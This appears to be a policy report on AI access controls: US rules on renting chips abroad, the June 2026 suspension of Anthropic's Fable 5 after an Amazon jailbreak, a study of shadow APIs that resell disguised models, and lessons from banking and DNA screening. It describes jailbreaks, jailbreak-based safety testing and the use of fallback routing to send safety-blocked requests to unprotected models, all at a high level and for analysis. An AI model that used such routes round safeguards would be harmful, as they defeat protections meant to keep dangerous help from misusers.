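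Government agencies apparently also disagreed over whether to issue the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign of the disagreement.

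For most operators, the legal doubts will matter less than being able to buy more chips. A Malaysian data centre might win an argument about the limits of American law and still find that no supplier wants to sell to it.

### Reactions up to early December 2026

Malaysia has much to lose because its data centres have attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that he also asked Washington to explain how the rule applies to data centres that serve third parties, and that he planned to inform all 117 approved projects once he had an official answer.

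Malaysia's government has good reason to cooperate, because BIS has warned that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter limits on chips. The government has also promised to tell data centres not to lease space or provide services to companies on the US blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

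Cooperation will take time, because the trade ministry doesn't yet have details of the operators' customers in China. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) quotes Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, who finds this understandable because operators previously had no duty to disclose such information and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Tan adds that colocation operators, which provide the building and power for other companies' machines, may not know who ultimately uses those machines. Malaysia plans to make data centres declare their electricity use and their imports of US-controlled GPUs. That would give it a register of the relevant sites, which neither the United States nor the commercial directories have.

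The Chinese government objected at once. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Neither ministry specified what China would do. Restricting materials that chipmakers need would affect the whole industry, while banning purchases of American chips would mostly hurt Chinese companies that still want them.

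John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years.

Nvidia and the companies that build servers with its chips will have to do much of the enforcement. BIS presumably made silence count against the seller because these companies have a commercial interest in selling to as many data centres as possible. While GPUs are scarce, a seller can turn away a suspicious buyer and find another. When demand falls, it will have more reason to accept a buyer's weak explanation.

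### Movement so far, and forecasts

The clearest observed cases of customers adapting to a control without giving up computing power happened before the rule. When the United States stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips, some of them rented chips abroad. The Malaysian rental of 2025 then moved from one company name to another when audits tightened. The controls still burdened these customers, who had to ship data abroad and pay intermediaries.

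It is too early to see who will leave because of the new rule. Shares in Malaysian data-centre companies dropped on 17 November, before it took effect. MN Holdings fell by as much as 19% during the day, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). The drop is evidence of what investors feared, but it doesn't show that any provider closed, cancelled a site or lost a customer.

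Forecasts for Malaysia are mostly mild. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the restrictions could lower the country's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in its worst case, which combines a six-month disruption to data centres with delays to a quarter of ongoing construction. The economy was growing by more than 5% a year in late 2026. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, expected demand to remain solid. He argued that Western hyperscalers dominate the Malaysian market and mostly use the capacity themselves. If he is right, most of the industry has few Chinese tenants to lose, and a smaller group of local providers will bear the losses.

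Where the Chinese customers would go is also uncertain. Those that train models need many connected chips, so they might apply for licences through their current providers, rent in the United States or use Chinese chips at home. Those that only run models could more easily split their rentals among unconnected providers. For example, a company that wants 10,000 H100s could rent 757 from each of 13 providers and the remaining 159 from another. BIS could try to treat the sites as linked if the company balances its traffic across them, but no single provider would see the whole arrangement.

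The February deadline should produce better evidence. If BIS grants most applications, providers will have little reason to drop their Chinese customers, and the rule will mainly serve as a register of large rentals. If BIS refuses most of them, providers will have to choose between those customers and their supply of American chips. A provider that chooses the customers will leave the regulated market and keep running the machines it already has.

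## Where customers go when lawful access to a model closes

The US government restricted access to two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, five months before it restricted the rental of chips abroad. Anthropic responded by switching both models off worldwide, including for Americans. Customers who lose access to a closed model can wait, choose another lawful model, or look for a supplier that nobody controls. The substitutes of this last kind that matter for a minimum standard are open-weight models at independent hosts and shadow APIs.

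### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Calls from Amazon and at least five other companies to senior officials led to the shutdown, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

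On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

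A second letter, on 26 June, exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as a list of organisations and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) puts the list at roughly 100 American organisations. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

This was a licence order rather than a minimum standard, because it named two models from one company and set no level of safety that Anthropic could meet to keep them running. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic learned from conversations that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards.

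The negotiations produced something like a standard. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and reported that it stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. But no published rule establishes whether a similar classifier would be enough for another developer. A bipartisan group in the House of Representatives asked the administration whether rival companies should expect the same treatment, as Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that no interagency review of the order had taken place and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

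### Whether using a model is an export

According to Mondaq, the letter cited two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia, will get the product. Commerce used the second to cover all foreigners worldwide, which is unprecedented.

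The order also assumes that letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this stretches the definition of an export considerably. American export rules do treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer, and never sees the weights or the source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release.

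Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. But in a close parallel, the export rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

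Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The order is harder to defend legally than the November rule on renting out chips, where BIS can at least point to a physical product.

### What the shutdown shows about exit

The order also affected access through companies other than Anthropic. AWS (2026) had been selling Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock, which keeps customers' data within Amazon's infrastructure, and through a platform that Anthropic operates and Amazon bills for. After the order, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions, according to Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 across Copilot, its coding assistant, on the same day.

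Access returned slightly less uniformly. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July and promised to re-enable it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's platform as quickly as possible. Vercel's AI Gateway, an intermediary, also restored the model on 1 July.

A supplier that can't tell which customers a rule covers may have to drop them all. The 2024 proposal to identify foreign cloud customers would have helped, but knowing who holds an account isn't enough. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that the restriction could extend to internal tools, automated agents and any system that routes requests to the models. An American bank with one foreign contractor would have had to keep that contractor away from every program that used Fable 5. Anthropic would have struggled to arrange this with all its business customers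 on a Friday evening.

The case is weak evidence of how suppliers respond to a minimum standard, because a standard normally gives them months to prepare. Anthropic also wanted to return and had the staff to build a new classifier in two weeks. A small host that leaves because an audit costs more than its profit is in a different position.

The shutdown shows how well authorised resellers follow a developer's instructions. Anthropic asked its resellers to switch the models off, and they did, so it didn't have to find Copilot's users or Amazon's customers one by one. A developer can't cut off access through open-weight hosts this way.

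### Open-weight models as a substitute

Most people who lost access to Fable 5 had easier options than switching to an open-weight model. They could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, through the same accounts, and models from OpenAI and Google also remained available. Customers who moved to any of these still had a supplier under American jurisdiction.

A weaker model may have been good enough for the task that alarmed the government. Anthropic tested several other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing that the order was unnecessary. But if the tests are right, the order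 denied attackers very little of what Amazon had demonstrated. The tests don't show whether a better jailbreak could have drawn out abilities that only the newest model has.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026, according to the National Law Review. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. The gap may be smaller in some fields. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, led a major coding leaderboard ahead of Fable 5, though that result is little evidence of how it performs on other kinds of work. Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights by 27 July.

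If open-weight models stay six to eight months behind the frontier, a government that closes access to a new frontier model keeps its abilities from open-weight users for roughly that long. After that, anyone with a suitable server can run something similar. A customer who needs only what frontier models could do eight months ago can switch to an open-weight model now without losing quality.

A customer who moves to an open-weight model on an independent host loses several safeguards. Fable 5's protection includes its training to refuse dangerous requests, classifiers that check requests and answers, and later analysis of misuse patterns. Only the training is part of a model's weights, and whoever holds the weights can remove it with further training. An independent host can run its own classifiers and close accounts, but the model's developer can't require it to, and can't repair a safeguard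 that fails. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's classifier for all its users at once, whereas thousands of downloaded copies of an open-weight model stay unchanged until each host updates them.

Some customers may see the loss of a safeguard as a benefit. Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers' data to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. GitHub notes that the requirement applies to no other Claude model in Copilot, and Anthropic admits that it loses business because of the policy. A law firm with confidential files and no intention of misusing the model might prefer an open-weight host that deletes everything immediately. A minimum standard that made long retention compulsory would push both such customers and the people it was meant to catch towards hosts outside the standard.

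Foreign customers have a further reason to move, which is that the US government could cut off their access. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that American AI companies would suffer too if their government could turn off access "from one day to the next". It could not do this to an open-weight model running on a server in the customer's own country. Macron's remark is evidence that foreign governments are worried about losing access, but not that customers had acted on the same worry.

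### What 61% of one router's traffic means

In mid-2026, Chinese models accounted for roughly 61% of the tokens that OpenRouter processed, according to The National Law Review. That figure doesn't show that the June order led any customers to switch to them.

The 61% figure doesn't show whether the share changed. If it was already 61% in May, the Commerce Department's order may have had no effect. A rise after 12 June would more strongly suggest an effect, but GLM-5.2 also appeared in mid-June, and a good new model at a low price would attract customers even without the order.

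Token share is also a poor measure of how many customers use a model. Suppose 20 of a router's 100 customers use Chinese models, and each sends six times as many tokens as each of the other 80. Chinese models then account for 120 of every 200 tokens, or 60%, but only 20% of customers. Long automated coding jobs on cheap models could easily produce a sixfold difference in tokens per customer.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical either. A router appeals to people who want to compare models and switch between them, and the figure leaves out companies that buy Claude through AWS or directly from Anthropic. A model's country of origin also doesn't show who hosts it. An American host can run GLM-5.2 in Texas, and a customer who switches to that host is still within reach of American law. The displacement formula used earlier depends on the share of customers who move to *unregulated hosts*.

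The shutdown would make a fairly good natural experiment because it began and ended on known dates. A router could compare later requests from accounts that used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June with those from similar accounts that had never used it. If the first group sent more requests to open-weight models after 12 June and the second group didn't, the order would be a likely cause. The share of that increase that still went to those models after 1 July would measure lasting displacement. However, three days of use before the shutdown is a short baseline, and many customers were probably still trying the model out.

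### How the CISPA researchers found shadow APIs

A customer who wants a particular closed model but can't lawfully buy it may turn to a shadow API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of this market from CISPA, a German research centre for information security, defines a shadow API as a service that sells access using its own credentials, hides its route to the model and bypasses the developer's regional limits. This definition excludes OpenRouter, which discloses where it sends requests, and official channels such as Azure.

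The researchers started with papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2024. Of 2,113 papers with published code, 92 used a language model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The code for 21 of the 92, or 23%, contained the address of a shadow API. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects with the same addresses, collected any new addresses from those projects, and repeated the search until they found nothing new.

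The final count was 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Most of the papers' authors worked in places where developers restrict access, such as China. The figure of 187 may somewhat overstate the number of affected papers, because a service's address in published code doesn't prove that a paper's results came through that service. It also greatly understates how many people use the services, because it covers only researchers who publish their code.

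Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Only one service had a valid Chinese internet registration, and only one named a company as its legal operator. Eleven ran on freely available software, mostly OneAPI and its offshoot NewAPI, which combine several developers' models behind one interface and manage the resale of access, so opening such a service takes very little engineering. Closing one is also easy, and four of the 17 had stopped operating by April 2026. The researchers found no evidence that their work had caused the closures.

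### Which model the customer gets

Zhang and colleagues tested three popular services, which they call A, E and H, between September and December 2025. They bought access to the same eight models from each service: three from OpenAI, three from Google and two from DeepSeek. This gave them 24 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model sold by one service.

The researchers checked each endpoint's identity with LLMmap, a program that sends a model a fixed set of questions and measures how closely its answers resemble those of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. At another three, the closest match was the advertised model, but the answers differed from the official ones by more than the researchers' limit.

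| | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the identity check, of 8 endpoints | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Answers statistically different from official ones, of 22 comparisons | 19 | 7 | 14 |
| Average loss of accuracy in mathematics and science, in percentage points | 9.8 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| Average loss of accuracy in medicine and law, in percentage points | 17.0 | 15.7 | 14.8 |

The 11 failures behind the headline figure of 45.83% may not all be fraud. Only four matched a model from a different developer. For example, GPT-5 at services A and E looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. The other seven matched another model from the same developer, and in four of those cases the match was newer or larger than the model the customer had ordered. A seller has little reason to replace GPT-5-mini with the full GPT-5, so some of these failures may come from careless routing or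 errors in the test.

The test makes mistakes, but probably too few to explain the result. The researchers built six endpoints, three that served the model they advertised and three that served a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the genuine ones in 3% of trials and missed 5% of the substitutions. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 genuine endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. The real services may be harder to judge, however, because they can switch models from one request to the next.

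The GPT-5 match is the most puzzling. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the two suspect endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5, and a model as small as GLM-4-9B is very unlikely to come that close. Qwen2.5-7B, the small model that seemed to replace GPT-4o-mini at service H, scored 3% on these problems against 14% for the official model, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can score close to the original on standard tests. The services behind the GPT-5 endpoints may have sent different requests to different models, or LLMmap may have misidentified the model.

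A second method compares the statistical distribution of answers without identifying the model. It detected significant differences in 40 of 66 comparisons. It is less sensitive than LLMmap, missing about 19% of substitutions in the laboratory trial.

### Accuracy and safety

The largest loss of accuracy occurred at endpoints that had passed the identity check. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through the official API, but about 37% through each of the three services. Its accuracy on legal questions fell by 40 to 43 points. This model accounts for most of the average losses in medicine and law shown in the table.

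All three services failed by nearly the same amount, so a common cause is more likely than three separate frauds. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the genuine model but cut back the reasoning it does before answering, which saves money. The sellers might share a supplier, or use the same resale software with the same default setting. According to the paper, customers can't avoid the problem by paying more, because price didn't predict the loss of accuracy. But with only 24 endpoints, a moderate effect of price could easily have gone unnoticed.

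The shadow APIs were unpredictable in safety tests, but they weren't generally more willing than the official APIs to help with harmful requests. The researchers sent harmful requests in four known jailbreak formats and had another model score how harmful the answers were, from 0 to 1. In one format, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 and the shadow versions about 0.67, so the official model gave more harmful answers. In another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through service A and 0.02 through the official API, both very low. A lower score may just mean that the model was too weak to produce a useful answer.

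These tests cover only single answers. The more serious problem is that resale makes customers harder to supervise. A developer that sees misuse from a reseller's account can't easily tell which of the reseller's customers is responsible, and closing the account cuts off the innocent ones too. Customers also send their prompts to a reseller they don't know, who may read or keep them. They can lose the service without notice and have nobody to ask for a refund, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict sales by region and OpenAI warns that resale from unsupported countries can lead to suspension.

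| | Closed model through an official channel | Open-weight model at an independent host | Shadow API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests | The developer's, sometimes with the cloud's own | Whatever the host chooses | The developer's, if the seller uses the real model |
| Action against one abuser | Developer or reseller can close the account | Host can close the account | Developer sees only the seller's account |
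| Repair of a broken safeguard | Developer can update it for everyone | Each host must update its own copy | Depends on the seller's hidden route |
| Certainty about the model | High | Depends on the host | Low at the three services tested |

### How far the sample reaches

The researchers tested three of 17 services and say their results on identity and accuracy don't extend to the other 14. They chose the three for popularity, public access and range of models. Smaller services might be worse, or might survive on a reputation for honesty among a few customers. Sellers that serve criminals or ordinary consumers wouldn't appear in academic code.

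The study shows that a substantial minority of one well-educated group got around limits on access, mostly regional restrictions, high prices or payment problems, and left public evidence of doing so. It ended half a year before the June order, so it can't show that the order led anyone to use a shadow API.

Shadow APIs could not replace Fable 5 during the June shutdown, because resellers need a working account and Anthropic had closed the model to every account. Anyone who offered "Fable 5" to the public in the last two weeks of June was almost certainly selling something else. Shadow APIs help excluded customers when the developer still serves others, as it does when a rule makes it drop one country or refuse customers without identification.

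### Lists of authorised resellers

A developer could publish a list of every company allowed to resell its models. Zhang and colleagues distinguished official channels from shadow APIs by features that would make reasonable criteria for the list: a documented route to the model, a verifiable company, legal terms and respect for regional limits. The list would have helped a researcher who didn't realise that a cheap service was unofficial. Conference reviewers could also use it to question a paper's methods. Zhang and colleagues ask conferences to treat undisclosed endpoints as a risk to reproducibility.

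The June shutdown supports the idea indirectly, since AWS and GitHub withdrew the models when Anthropic told them to. But the study didn't test whether lists change what buyers do. Many of the users it found were in restricted regions, where they would only learn from a list that no authorised seller would serve them. To reduce that demand, the paper suggests cheaper academic access and joint projects in which a co-author in a permitted region runs the tests, but neither would help customers outside academia.

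### Proof of which model is running

Identity tests have the best experimental support of the three remedies. A regulator could use them to select endpoints for a closer look, but they are too unreliable for automatic fines. Suppose it scans 1,000 endpoints, of which 100 secretly run a different model. At its laboratory error rates, LLMmap would catch 95 of these and wrongly flag 27 of the other 900, so more than a fifth of its flags would be false.

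Zhang and colleagues recommend combining the identity test with the statistical comparison, repeated accuracy tests and a check of who runs the service. The accuracy tests are needed because all three Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints passed the identity test but failed most of the medical exam. The checks also have to continue, since a seller can change models after passing. Some sellers already display "model verification passed" badges, which a buyer can't confirm.

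Secure hardware could offer stronger proof. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and produce a signed statement of what is running there, so a host could prove that it was using a particular set of weights. This suits open-weight models best, because anyone can compare the statement with the published weights. For a closed model, the developer would have to cooperate.

Checking that a shadow API serves the model it advertises mainly protects the buyer. Gemini-2.5-pro passed the identity check at all three services, but the customers who used it there were still getting around Google's regional limits. A perfect test would even help the more honest shadow APIs by letting them prove that they sell the real model.

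### Duties on routers

Standards could require routers and other intermediaries to disclose which host serves each request, stop selling a model when its developer withdraws it, and pass on enough information to identify abusers. OpenRouter already discloses hosts, so the first requirement is feasible. Intermediaries can also withdraw a model quickly, as GitHub did in June. It is much less certain that they can identify the person behind each request, since Anthropic couldn't do so for its own users.

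A regulator might also consider a duty covering fallbacks, which send a blocked request to another model. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks some harmless coding requests, so Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, advised Vercel's customers to set up fallbacks. Anthropic's own products send blocked requests to Opus 4.8. This is sensible for someone fixing an ordinary bug. But if a customer can choose any fallback, a request that Fable 5's classifier blocks as dangerous could go to an open-weight model with no classifier. The customer would then reach a less protected host within seconds, without opening a new account.

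A rule could require router operators to distinguish safety refusals from technical failures and forward refused requests only to models with comparable safeguards. The router would need the reason for each refusal, and someone would have to decide which safeguards are comparable. Operators outside the regulator's jurisdiction could ignore the rule, and a determined customer could copy the prompt into another model by hand. The rule would mainly stop automatic displacement, which may be the kind customers notice least.

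## What customer checks did to banking and DNA synthesis

Banks have had to check customers for money laundering for decades, and some DNA manufacturers began screening orders in the late 2000s. Both industries have a much longer record than AI hosting for judging whether such checks make suppliers leave a market, and whether customers then switch to suppliers that check less.

### Why banks closed whole categories of account

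Anti-money-laundering laws require banks to identify their customers and the owners of corporate customers, watch for unusual payments, report suspicious ones and keep records. Banks that neglect these duties can face very large penalties. In 2012, HSBC paid $1.9 billion to settle US allegations that it had, among other things, let Mexican drug cartels launder money.

Many banks reacted by closing accounts for an entire type of business or an entire country, a practice called de-risking. In 2013, Barclays moved to drop many money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, which handled much of the money that Somalis in Britain sent home.

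A bank might drop a whole category of customers even if it believes that most of them are honest. Suppose 100 money-transfer firms, about 95 of them honest, each earn a bank $10,000 a year, and a proper review of one firm costs $15,000 a year. Reviewing them all would cost $1.5 million a year, but the firms would bring in at most $1 million. Keeping them all without reviews would bring in $1 million, but even a 1 in 500 yearly chance of a $1 billion fine would cost $2 million a year on average. The bank therefore does best by closing all 100 accounts.

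The law requires banks only to check customers carefully, but a bank bears the whole penalty for one bad customer and earns very little from a good one. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 in June 2026 for a similar reason, because it couldn't separate the users it had to exclude from the rest.

### Fewer correspondent banks

The best data on de-risking come from correspondent banking, in which a bank holds an account for a foreign bank and makes payments on its behalf. The correspondent bank knows the foreign bank but usually not the people behind each payment, just as a compute provider knows a model host but not its users.

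| Period | Relationships counted | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 to 2017 | US dollar | 23% |
| 2011 to 2017 | All currencies | 15.5% |
| 2011 to 2018 | All currencies | Nearly 20% |
| 2011 to 2022 | All currencies | About 25% |

The figures up to 2017 come from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, as reported in ABA Banking Journal's *Basel* (2018). The later figures come from the Bank for International Settlements and a committee of central banks that it hosts, as reported in Central Banking's *New data reveals 20% drop in correspondent banking* and Trade Treasury Payments' *Engineering resilience*. A loss of 25% over 11 years is about 2.6% a year, so the decline was gradual. Trade Treasury Payments reports that it slowed further in 2024 and 2025.

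Central Banking's *CPMI tracks further decline in correspondent banking* reports that the number of correspondents fell in every region, most in Latin America and least in North America. The loss was probably bearable for many countries. The Bank for International Settlements' *New correspondent banking data* (2019) found that most jurisdictions still had more than 100 active relationships, although the network was becoming more concentrated.

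Losing the same percentage of correspondent banks does far more harm to a country that starts with four than to one that starts with 400. The Pacific Islands Forum, an organisation of the region's governments, described the number of correspondents serving Pacific banks as "unsustainably low" in its *2025 Annual Report for the Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationships Project*. The report named seasonal workers and small businesses among those who suffer, though anti-money-laundering laws were not meant to stop either group.

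### Regulation, profit and informal channels

These counts don't measure how much of the decline was due to regulation and how much to profit. In a 2020 study of the decline for the Bank for International Settlements, the economists Rice, von Peter and Boar found that banks withdrew more from countries with weak governance and weak controls on illicit money. This points towards regulation as a cause, because customer checks are harder and fines more likely in such countries.

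But the countries that lost most were often small as well. The Bank for International Settlements listed the 50 territories with the largest declines in 2019. Of these, 36 had not been on the previous year's list, and most of those 36 were small islands and dependent territories with very low scores on Transparency International's corruption index. A bank could have left such a place because it feared a fine or because it did very little business there.

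The two causes also work together. If a correspondent account earns $50,000 a year and the checks on it cost $20,000, the bank keeps it. If stricter regulation raises the cost of the checks to $60,000, the bank closes the account as unprofitable. An account that earns $5 million would stay open either way. So probably no one could assign a meaningful percentage to each cause, and a regulator who hears that suppliers left "for commercial reasons" shouldn't conclude that the rules had no effect.

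Much less is known about where the customers went. People who lose access to banks can send money through informal brokers, who pay out cash in the recipient's country and settle among themselves later. Central Banking reported in 2019 that observers feared, but had not measured, a shift to unregulated "shadow payments". In some places, both the number of correspondents and the value of payments fell. The Bank for International Settlements said these places may have sent and received less money, or may have used channels outside the network its data cover.

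The displacement formula requires the share of customers who moved to unregulated suppliers, and nobody has a reliable figure for banking. Banking is good evidence that customer checks can make suppliers drop customers, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many of those customers move to less careful suppliers.

### How DNA suppliers screen

Laboratories buy synthetic DNA by sending a manufacturer the sequence they want. A manufacturer that screens orders compares the sequence with databases of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Most customers who order such sequences have good reasons, such as developing vaccines.

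In 2009, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members agree to screen both orders and customers. Its 36 members now have about 80% of the global market, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Only members that earn more than $5 million a year from gene synthesis can vote.

That market share overstates coverage. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), by staff of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA. A third are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the EU. Even if all 36 consortium members made DNA of this length, they would be only 18% of suppliers. Some non-members screen too, but a malicious buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't. Model hosting also has many small companies.

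Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away. Gammack, an industry executive, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a supplier that skips screening may win the order. IFP adds that suppliers see little benefit from screening, because nobody is known to have built a weapon from synthetic DNA and investigators would struggle to trace one to the DNA's manufacturer. Independent tests have found the industry's screening inadequate against a determined buyer.

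Larger manufacturers have therefore asked for mandatory rules. They would gain if cheaper rivals had to bear the same costs, so their support is weak evidence that the burden on small companies would be light. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) favours mandatory screening but warns that it could entrench large suppliers, who can comply more easily.

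### The law in the United States, Britain and the EU

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened. Suppliers only had to attest that they did.

A stricter policy replaced the framework on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients must now buy from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

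- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA sequence) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will also test suppliers itself. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

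Privately funded buyers remain free to use any supplier, and a supplier that serves only them has no duty to screen. NTI, a security organisation, is campaigning for Congress to combine two pending bills and cover the whole market. The Senate bill, S. 3741, would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

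Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024 that asks DNA suppliers to verify every customer's identity and have customers update their details every 18 months. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported in August 2026 that ministers were considering a legal duty, but it relied on unnamed sources.

The EU would go furthest. The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk, and fines could reach 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027.

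Therefore, none of the three required all suppliers to screen in 2026. We can't yet tell from the industry how many small companies a mandatory standard would drive out.

### How many suppliers have to screen

IFP argues that screening is still useful even if one supplier is careless. In its model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but the benefit rises quickly above 50–60%. IFP wants 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) repeated that target in November.

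The reason is that a refusal can have consequences. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, each catches 90% of bad orders, and the buyer can't tell which ones screen. A first order then gets through 28% of the time. If half of all refusals end the attempt, because the supplier alerts the police or the buyer loses heart, the buyer eventually succeeds about 44% of the time. With only 20% of suppliers screening, the figure is about 90%. (These are illustrative numbers, not IFP's.)

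A refused buyer who can keep trying will eventually succeed at either level of coverage. Screening by most suppliers is much more effective when they also report the orders they refuse.

The argument also depends on buyers not knowing which suppliers screen. IFP opposes public lists of suppliers that screen, since they would show bad actors whom to avoid. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where LoJack was introduced, although fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. A law requiring all suppliers to screen keeps some of this uncertainty even if compliance is imperfect.

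Under the new US policy, researchers need to know which suppliers are certified so they can buy only from them. Identifying those suppliers also helps bad actors avoid them, although some uncertified suppliers may screen too. A list of authorised AI resellers would have the same drawback.

### Remedies and their measured results

Under **risk-based duties**, a supplier must check risky customers thoroughly and ordinary ones lightly. These duties have been part of international anti-money-laundering standards for years, and the body that sets the standards has said it did not intend banks to drop whole classes of customer. Correspondent banking relationships nevertheless fell by 4.1% in 2017 and 3.5% in 2018. They might have fallen faster without this approach, so the figures don't prove that it failed. But a bank that still faces a huge fine for one mistake has the same reason to drop risky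 customers, even if it is told to judge each one individually.

DNA suppliers can more easily decide when to investigate further because they can judge from the order itself, whereas banks and compute providers have to judge risk mostly from who the customer is.

**Shared screening tools** have the best measured results, though only on the cost and accuracy of customer checks. Free software can already compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences, so the main expense is checking customers. According to IFP, one study found that AI assistance cut that cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer and was at least as accurate as a human reviewer. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so the cost of the check falls from 7–20% of the price to less than 2%. The study did not measure whether more small suppliers began to screen or stayed in business.

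A researcher could also prove her identity once and use the credential with every supplier. Sentinel Bio is funding such a system, which has no results yet.

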